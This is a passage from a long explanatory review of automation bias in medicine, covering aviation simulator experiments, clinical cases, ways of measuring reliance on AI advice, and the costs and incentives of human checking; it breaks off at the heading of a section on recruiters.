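# Automation bias in medicine: why clinicians and patients defer to accurate AI, and what this does to human oversight

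## What automation bias is and where the idea came from

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong because the system gives no warning, instead of seeking out and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits described it in the 1990s. It has since become a concern in medicine, where software analyzes scans and checks prescriptions, and where doctors and patients now put questions to large language models (AI systems, such as those behind chatbots, that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language).

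PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital medication error that shows one form of automation bias, drawing on a 2016 bulletin from the medication-safety organisation ISMP Canada. An elderly patient came into hospital with new seizures, and the admission orders included 300 mg of the anticonvulsant phenytoin every evening, handwritten under its brand name, Dilantin. Staff copied the order correctly onto the patient's medication record, and a nurse cosigned it. But the screen of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, a drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse who fetched the dose noticed the mismatch and assumed the screen was right. By the next morning the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

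The other form is harder to see, because there is no alarm or wrong instruction to question. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015, after a congenital heart defect had killed his father at 56. According to the court record in FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the clinic ran a set of tests and sent the figures to a company in Texas, whose software marked each result normal or abnormal. The software's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. By his mother's testimony, he left with "a clean bill of health" and no referral for further heart tests. He died 17 days later of an arrhythmia, which the autopsy traced to a congenital disease of the heart muscle. The parties dispute who was at fault, and an appeal court sent part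 of the case back for trial. The report also listed his electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) as normal, based on a medical provider's own reading, so a more suspicious clinician may well not have found the defect.

The nurse made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation from the system. The Sampson case resembles an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Both terms come from the aviation research, where the original idea was broad. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), defined the bias by the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Some later definitions are narrower. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a tendency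 to accept recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. That fits the nurse, who could see the contradictory information, but it leaves out people who never looked for any, and not looking causes most omission errors.

Complacency is a related term for monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes call for, whereas automation bias concerns the decisions people make. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when they are near the end of a shift. Complacency and automation bias overlap considerably in practice, and one influential theory explains both in terms of attention.

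The same errors occur with newer systems more advanced than a dispensing cabinet. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a case report from surgical care, describes a team that asked ChatGPT about a patient on blood thinners without telling it that the dose was a low, preventive one. The model cited studies of patients on full treatment doses. The team concluded that the patient should stay on the current drug and did not need a filter in the main vein to catch clots. Consultants from another team spotted the mismatch in dose. Omission errors have also appeared recently in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave a cancer case the all-clear, and that they spent less time looking at those cases. But the same radiologists handled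 false alarms well, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) noted.

### The flight-simulator experiment

By the 1990s, cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults. The industry had pushed for this because investigators attributed so many accidents to human error. The psychologist Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago, working with Kathleen Mosier and NASA, suspected that the aids were also creating a new kind of error. This was hard to confirm because people miss things on dull monitoring tasks whether or not a computer is helping them, so a pilot who overlooks a fault that the computer also missed might have overlooked it anyway.

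*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) settled that doubt with a control group. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge drifted into its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

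The aid was right in 88 of 100 events. In six it gave no message although something had happened, and in the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that their instruments never would, so the students could always check the aid by looking at another part of the screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
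|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid gave no message | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none to follow |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The second row removes that doubt, because students without the aid saw the same six events on the same screen and almost never missed them. Commission errors have no such comparison, since students without the aid had no directives to follow. Still, only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

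The students guessed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was perfect does not explain their errors. Both omission and commission errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task (the correlations were 0.44 and 0.66, respectively). Students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and rated the work just as hard, so they did not put the freed attention to use elsewhere.

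Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses than those without it, as the bottom row of the table shows. They gave about eleven more on the events the aid handled well and about six fewer on the rest. The abstract of the 1999 article states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Judged by its users' total score, the aid was worth installing, even though its users made errors that unaided people hardly ever make. Much of the later argument about AI in medicine is about the same trade-off.

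### What professional pilots added

Automation bias also affects professional pilots, who might be expected to take more care than students flying for course credit. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire shows up on five indicators besides the computer's alert. When the computer gave a false fire alert during the flight, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

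The pilots knew the rule and agreed with it, but broke it anyway. They also already knew that machines make mistakes, so telling people this may not be enough to cure automation bias.

Mosier and colleagues put pilots of modern, computer-equipped aircraft through similar scenarios. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot who acts on an alert alone may therefore sincerely recall having confirmed it. If clinicians' memories work the same way, asking a doctor after an error whether he or she checked the AI's answer is a poor way to find out. The study also looked at whether pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked more, and related work tested crews of two. Both topics belong with the remedies.

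### Misuse, disuse and justified deference

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

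Design choices often cause disuse. According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly results from false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous condition, and that an alarm catches that patient but also goes off for 5% of the healthy ones. It will give about 50 false alarms for every correct one. A nurse who learns from experience to ignore the alarm is being reasonable, but will eventually ignore it when it is right.

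For single decisions, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Both terms describe an outcome without specifying its cause. But Alberdi (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" encourages a mistaken idea of why people err with computer support, which leads managers to choose training and new procedures that address only some of the causes.

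Deference means adopting the system's answer over one's own. It can be the correct thing to do, so the fact that a doctor followed the machine is often not enough to show bias. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a system gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23% of the questions, made up of 19% where only the system is right (0.95 × 0.20) and 4% where only the doctor is right (0.05 × 0.80). The system is therefore right in about 83% of the disagreements, and a doctor with nothing else to go on does best by always deferring.

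The nurse at the dispensing cabinet had the medication record to hand, and the prescriber's original order would have settled the question. Deference becomes automation bias when it replaces a check like this and the check would not have supported deferring.

In daily work the two are hard to tell apart, because the person behaves the same way in both. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment on software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. When the software was correct, it cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. When it gave false alerts or missed needed ones, errors rose by 86.6%. The same readiness to follow the software can produce both the gain and the harm, and nobody has reason to notice it while the software is right. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ordinary practice in which clinicians accepted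 a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unneeded drugs.

### Why medicine is the test case

In medicine, both clinicians and patients can defer to AI, whereas in a cockpit it is the pilots who defer to automation. Clinicians use AI at work, and patients ask chatbots at home, perhaps before or instead of seeing a clinician. Both groups can rely on AI too much or too little. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) counts both automation bias and algorithm aversion among the main risks. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take a computer's advice even when it is good.

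Automation bias is a pressing problem because medicine's safety arrangements assume that a person will catch the machine's errors. The company in the Sampson case based its defence on that assumption, arguing that its program only screened and that the physician then applied medical judgment to the report. Medical writers rely on it too. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* (2026), a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, calls continuous physician supervision essential for patient safety, directly after warning that physicians trust automated output too much.

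The students in the simulator had an easier job than any such supervisor because they could check each message against a gauge that was never wrong, yet they still followed two-thirds of the bad directives. A clinician who doubts an AI's reading of a scan may have only another ambiguous scan to compare it with, or may have to wait for a biopsy. A patient at home usually has neither the scan nor the training to read it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

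## How deference to AI is measured

Researchers usually judge an AI adviser by whether people give more right answers with it than without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 16 of which reported the accuracy of the final decision. Average accuracy can rise even when people make errors they would not have made alone. Suppose two doctors each answer 100 questions, one per patient, and using an AI raises both their scores from 70 to 80. The first doctor corrects 10 errors and makes no new ones. The second corrects 20 errors but also changes 10 right answers to wrong ones, so 10 of that doctor's patients are worse off because of the AI.

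To find those 10 patients, a researcher has to know what the doctor would have answered alone. Each case then falls into one of four combinations: the doctor and the AI are both right, both are wrong, only the AI is right, or only the doctor is right. Switching to the AI's answer helps when only the AI is right and hurts when only the doctor is right. Average accuracy shows only the net effect of these switches.

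Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people kept their own answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

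RSR = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who copies the AI every time has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A person has to tell good advice from bad to score high on both. Schemmer and colleagues left out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If a doctor and an AI both say melanoma and the doctor sticks with that diagnosis, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI.

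Either rate can be misleading on its own. In one arm of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the chosen reviews. Their RSR was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%. They switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28% of the cases where it would have misled them, which looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than an ability to spot errors. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a non-medical experiment, explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR.

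### A dermatology study, case by case

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used both rates to study physicians. They built CORA, a large language model assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. The physician judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, then kept or changed the original answer. Nobody told the physicians whether CORA was right.

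Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. Altogether they corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The published counts are enough to work out all four combinations:

| Physician's first answer and CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
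| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | 736 | 608 |

RAIR is therefore 110 out of 171, or 64%, and RSR is 31 out of 48, or 65%. Physicians changed from a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, 17 of them after wrong advice. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so RSR does not count them.

Chanda and colleagues describe this pattern as "discriminating rather than indiscriminate deference". Their description has some support, since the physicians took up right advice in 64% of the cases where it could help and gave up a right answer in only 35% of the cases where CORA wrongly contradicted it. They argue that automation bias would produce a high RAIR and an RSR close to zero. But by that standard, only a physician who almost always copied the AI would show automation bias. A physician who checked most answers and accepted the rest without checking would not, even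 though accepting those answers unchecked is automation bias in the sense used here.

The physicians also lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They rejected CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer after wrong advice 17 times. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5%, about five points above their actual score, but they would have lost all 48 answers that only the physician had right. They would have scored 94% if they had picked the right side in every disagreement.

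The measured rate of over-reliance also depends heavily on how it is defined. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong to begin with. By that definition, the physicians over-relied on 66% of CORA's wrong answers. Counting only the cases where they had first been right gives 35%. Either definition is legitimate, so readers comparing over-reliance rates across studies need to know which one each study used.

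### When a citation seems to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then split the disagreements by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | Supporting citation | No supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Took up right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

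When a citation seemed to support CORA, physicians switched to its answer in 77% of the cases where it was right and gave up their own right answer in 65% of the cases where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Without such a citation, the figures were 34% and 8%. Physicians then resisted wrong advice much better but also rejected two-thirds of the right advice.

A cited passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it covers the right disease or drug, even though it lacks the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, since it makes the answer look verifiable. Still, following the citations was sensible on average, since CORA was right in 84% of the 144 disagreements where a citation seemed supportive and one side was right.

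The evidence for the fall in RSR is thin. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 23 cases with a supporting citation and 79% to 100% for the 25 cases without one. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The cause is even less certain because nobody assigned supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after they had seen CORA's answer. They were told to judge the support separately from whether they thought the answer correct, but physicians who were already starting to agree with CORA may have rated its sources more favorably as a result. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this, in which right and wrong answers come with passages that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them, or with no passage at all.

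### Estimates on a scale

RAIR and RSR need answers that are either right or wrong. Many clinical judgments are numbers, such as the chance that a patient has cancer. For these, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, an algorithm puts it at 30%, and the doctor settles on 15%. The weight of advice is (15 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.25, so the doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the algorithm's estimate. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts the algorithm's estimate.

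Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, trace the measure to a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer, in which volunteers estimated numbers of infected cattle. The volunteers mostly gave other people's advice a weight of 0.2 to 0.3, and later experiments with human advisers seldom found weights near 0.5. When the adviser comes from the same group as the person being advised, averaging their two estimates gives the best accuracy, so people who stay well below 0.5 waste useful information. In Pálfi and colleagues' own experiment, family doctors gave more weight than this to an algorithm that calculated cancer risk, weighting it about equally with their own judgment.

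The measure works well for comparing sources of advice. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, asked 283 palliative care clinicians to estimate the chance that each of five patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. The clinicians then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. They all saw the same numbers, but the experimenters told a random half that the estimate came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from a clinician of a different profession. Clinicians gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 when they believed it came from the algorithm and 0.31 when they believed it came from a colleague. The experimenters had said that the algorithm was about as accurate as a doctor or a nurse, so nothing they had told the clinicians justified the extra weight.

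The weight of advice cannot be calculated when the first estimate already equals the advice, and Bruun and colleagues dropped such cases. They also capped the weight at 1 for clinicians who moved past the advice. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group copied the advice and half ignored it. The measure's main limitation is that it captures only how far people moved, not whether they should have. A doctor who moves halfway towards a badly wrong estimate gets the same score as one who moves halfway towards an accurate one, so researchers also need to know how good the advice was to identify over-reliance.

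### What three experimental designs can show

In the most common design, people answer, see the AI's advice and answer again. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. It is the only one of the three designs here that gives RAIR, RSR or the weight of advice directly. It also lets researchers compare the joint performance of the person and the AI against what an ideal combination of their judgments would achieve, a benchmark that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets out.

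One drawback is that people see the question again along with the advice, and they might have corrected some errors just by thinking again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of rethinking, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. Their counts suggest that rethinking alone corrected few errors. All 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right, and none of the 44 questions that both the physician and CORA had first got wrong ended in a right answer. This evidence is weak, because those questions may have been the hardest, and wrong advice may have discouraged physicians from rethinking them.

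A more serious drawback is that the design makes people examine the case before they see the AI's answer, whereas in a clinic the AI's answer may come first. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, note that systems in clinical use may be bedside alerts or tools that sort patients by urgency, which leave no natural point for a clinician to give a first answer. The design is also a poor way to study omission errors, because a participant who must record a first answer has already looked for the problem.

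A second design measures how wrong advice changes people's decisions, compared with right advice. The experimenters decide when the AI errs, ideally at random, and participants do not need to give an answer before seeing the advice. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 set of experiments, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or from a colleague. Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave flawed language-model advice to physicians trained in AI literacy.

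If a study doesn't record doctors' answers before they see the AI's, researchers can estimate only the average harm across a group. They can't tell which doctors gave up a right answer because of the AI and which would have been wrong anyway. The errors researchers plant in the AI's advice are also usually far more common than those of any system a hospital would buy. Someone who sees a mistake in every second case has good reason to stay alert, so these experiments may understate how much people defer to a system that errs once in 50 cases.

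In the third design, researchers give the AI to one group and withhold it from another. If they assign the groups at random, the comparison shows whether access to the tool helps overall, which is the most important question for a hospital deciding whether to buy it. Researchers can run this design in ordinary practice without asking anyone to record a first answer. But it has the same weakness as average accuracy. If both groups do equally well, the clinicians with the AI may have ignored it, or they may have done better on some patients and equally worse on others.

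Researchers can also combine designs. In the flight simulator, Skitka and colleagues withheld the aid from half the students and planted failures in the aid that the other half used.

Sivaraman and colleagues object that these designs usually score people on whether they accept or reject the AI's answer. Real clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or let it prompt a further test. An experiment may record that a wrong AI diagnosis misled a doctor, when in practice the doctor would have ordered a scan that revealed the true cause. The objection matters most for language models, which often answer in several paragraphs that are partly right. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have barely explored how to measure appropriate reliance on such output. The objection matters less where the question has one right answer and the doctor has to act on it at once, as with a drug dose.

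### Why stated trust is a poor guide

Asking people whether they trust an AI is much easier than running any of these experiments. But trust is an attitude, and it does not always match reliance, which is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust an adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

Physicians can follow a computer's advice without reporting much trust in it. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, doctors rating patients for admission to intensive care moved 34% of the way towards the computer's advice on average, although their median trust in it was only 4 out of 10. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only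 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel for a small pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 vignettes (written patient cases) with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The model's output was wrong by design in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on three questions about trust. They then learned whether it was correct, and won or lost points accordingly.

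Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones, before they had any feedback on them. But they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones. The ratings alone might therefore make the group look better at spotting errors than it was. One of the three trust questions was about how likely participants were to act on the recommendation, so the ratings should have tracked behaviour better than a pure measure of attitude would.

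Choudhury and colleagues point out that the result does not mean the nurses recognised the errors and accepted them anyway. An average rating can fall because some people rate wrong advice very low and reject it, even if those who accept it trust it completely.

The exact rates also depend on the researchers' decision to count 50 missing responses as rejections. With those responses excluded, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones. The task was partly outside the nurses' usual work, since nurses do not normally make all the diagnoses in primary care. Participants also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated, and some of those who accepted a wrong recommendation might have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone.

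## Why people check an accurate system less

In the earlier example, the doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The doctor does best by deferring whenever they disagree. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, they disagree on 23, and the AI is right on 19 of those and the doctor on four. They are both wrong on one other question. A doctor who always defers therefore gets 95 right, while one who never defers gets 80.

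A doctor who always follows the AI gives up the four answers that only the doctor had right. Picking the right side in every disagreement would bring the score to 99, but the doctor can't tell from a disagreement alone whether it is one of those four. Overriding the AI in a random half of the disagreements would save about two of the doctor's right answers and lose nine or ten of the AI's.

To beat both rules, the doctor needs some sign that the AI is wrong in the particular case. The surgical team that asked ChatGPT about blood thinners had one, because it had left the dose out of its question. The AI is right in 19 disagreements for every 4 in which the doctor is right, so a sign justifies overriding the AI outright only if it is nearly five times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

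A weaker sign can still justify a check. Suppose the sign appears in three of the four disagreements where the doctor is right and in five of the 19 where the AI is right, and that a further test shows which of them is right. Testing the eight patients with the sign and following the AI on everyone else gives 98 right answers, only one fewer than testing all 23 patients on whom they disagree.

Assuming that the doctor and the AI make errors independently may overstate the doctor's usefulness, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. If both were wrong on four questions in 100 instead of one, the doctor would be right where the AI was wrong on just one question, and even always choosing the better of their two answers would score only 96.

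An AI's low confidence can be a sign that a case needs a person, but sending the case to a person is not enough if the AI's answer comes with it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that passes people only the items the AI has low confidence in. The AI was right on just 46 of 122 such items, so they did need a person. But when people saw the AI's leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17 points on the items it had right and showed no clear gain on the items it had wrong, where they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A similar experiment on fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), had a better result when people saw the evidence the AI had gathered but not its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

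### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time that a clinician could spend on another patient. A check is worth making if:

error rate × chance of catching the error × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check catches half of all errors, each error does 100 units of harm, and the effort of a check is equivalent to 2 units of harm. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a check prevents an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of harm, so checking is worthwhile. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a check prevents an average of 0.5 units, a quarter of the effort it takes. The benefit equals the effort at an error rate of 4%.

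Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do, as well as on how often the system errs. If an error did 10,000 units of harm, the same check would be worthwhile as long as the system erred at least once in 2,500 cases.

In practice people also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice for office work. A checker needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there, each further minute being less likely to turn it up. An error takes ten minutes to repair if the checker finds it and costs 600 minutes later if nobody does. Lijo's formulas then give these results for someone who knows the AI's true error rate and wants to minimise the total time:

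| AI's error rate | Best length of check | Finished work with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | No check | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the checker saves more than 11 minutes, but the finished work is no better. Quality improves only once the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. The figures in the last column match exactly because of how Lijo assumes detection builds up over time, and under other assumptions they differ.

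These results assume that the checker knows the error rate. In the same example, someone who believes the AI errs 1% of the time, when it really errs 10% of the time, checks for less than a minute and lets errors through in 8.5% of the work. This person finishes each task about 12 minutes faster, but loses about 33 minutes per task once the later consequences of the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate by the same factor of ten loses only seven minutes per task, so where errors have serious consequences, trusting a system too little is safer than trusting it too much.

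Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling workers who divide limited time among many projects. As the AI improves, workers who judge it correctly put less effort into each project, complete more projects and produce more in total. If they overrate it, they can cut their effort so far that a more capable AI lowers total output.

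### When someone else bears the harm

The person checking often bears the burden of the check, while someone else suffers the harm if an error is missed. In the earlier example, the check imposes a burden of 2 units and prevents 5 units of harm on average. If the checker feels only a tenth of that harm, through conscience or fear of blame, the check is worth 0.5 units to the checker, who will skip it even though it would leave everyone together better off by 3 units. The system would have to be wrong 40% of the time before checking became worthwhile for the checker. Clinicians' workloads and legal liability affect both sides of this comparison. A patient at home bears all the harm and weighs it against the cost of seeing a doctor.

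An organisation could pay people to check, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes this problem, which the business-school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a hospital pays a reviewer for every correct final answer, and each check costs the reviewer 2 units. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check that catches half the errors raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%, so the payment must reach 40 units to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the same check raises the chance from 99% to 99.5%, and the payment must reach 400 units. The hospital also makes that larger payment nearly every time, whether or not the reviewer checked. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay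 depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may sensibly delay introducing a better system, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They also see an advantage in systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors.

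In an experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people without a suitable reward for verifying the AI's recommendations accepted them by default, even when their own judgment would have been better. Rewards that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks people completed.

### Divided attention

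People also check less without considering whether checking is worth the effort. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

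After about 20 minutes, people with a routine of constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people with one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do and the routine's reliability stayed constant.

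In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency with a theory of attention. They reviewed the experiments to that date and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Researchers had mostly treated automation bias separately, as a flaw in decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that it depends on similar lapses of attention, and that the person, the situation and the system together cause these lapses. A hospital can therefore make a careful doctor complacent by adding a second task that competes for the doctor's attention.

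### Rare errors are harder to find

Even people who keep looking miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Specialists at work also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workflow over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half the scans they saw showed cancer. The radiologists in the normal workflow missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers. A special reading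 session may also make people try harder, so rarity might not explain the whole difference. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the effect in baggage screeners and drivers too, and calls it particularly stubborn.

Part of the effect is that people become less ready to report a target when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data raised fewer false alarms but missed more targets as targets became rarer. In one of the paper's studies, where 10% of items contained a target, the average person missed more than half of the targets.

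When someone reviews an AI's output, the AI's errors are the rare targets. If the laboratory figures held for this reviewer, an AI that was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases would leave 16 errors after review, and one that was wrong in ten would leave three. Patients would be better off with the more accurate AI. But the reviewer would catch seven errors instead of 84, a twelvefold drop compared with the tenfold drop in errors, because the chance of catching each one would also fall. The cost condition above understates how quickly checking loses value if it assumes that this chance is fixed.

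### Learning from a run of right answers

A clinician usually has to judge a system's error rate from experience, and a run of right answers is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it seems. A system that is wrong 5% of the time will give 20 right answers in a row about 36% of the time. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls to 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI was below that rate, someone would need to check 352 outputs and find every one correct. Someone who has stopped checking can't add to that count, because they would count any errors they missed as right answers.

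A system can also get worse after people have come to know it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians used a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only six reported noticing the decline unprompted, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The physicians' average trust rating still fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Those who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer also lost confidence in their own first judgments, even though these had not become less accurate.

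*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, perhaps because they expect a machine to be perfect and judge each error harshly. The students in the flight simulator underestimated their aid's reliability but still relied on it too much, so correcting people's estimates of a system may not be enough to get them to check it.

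### An experiment with recruiters

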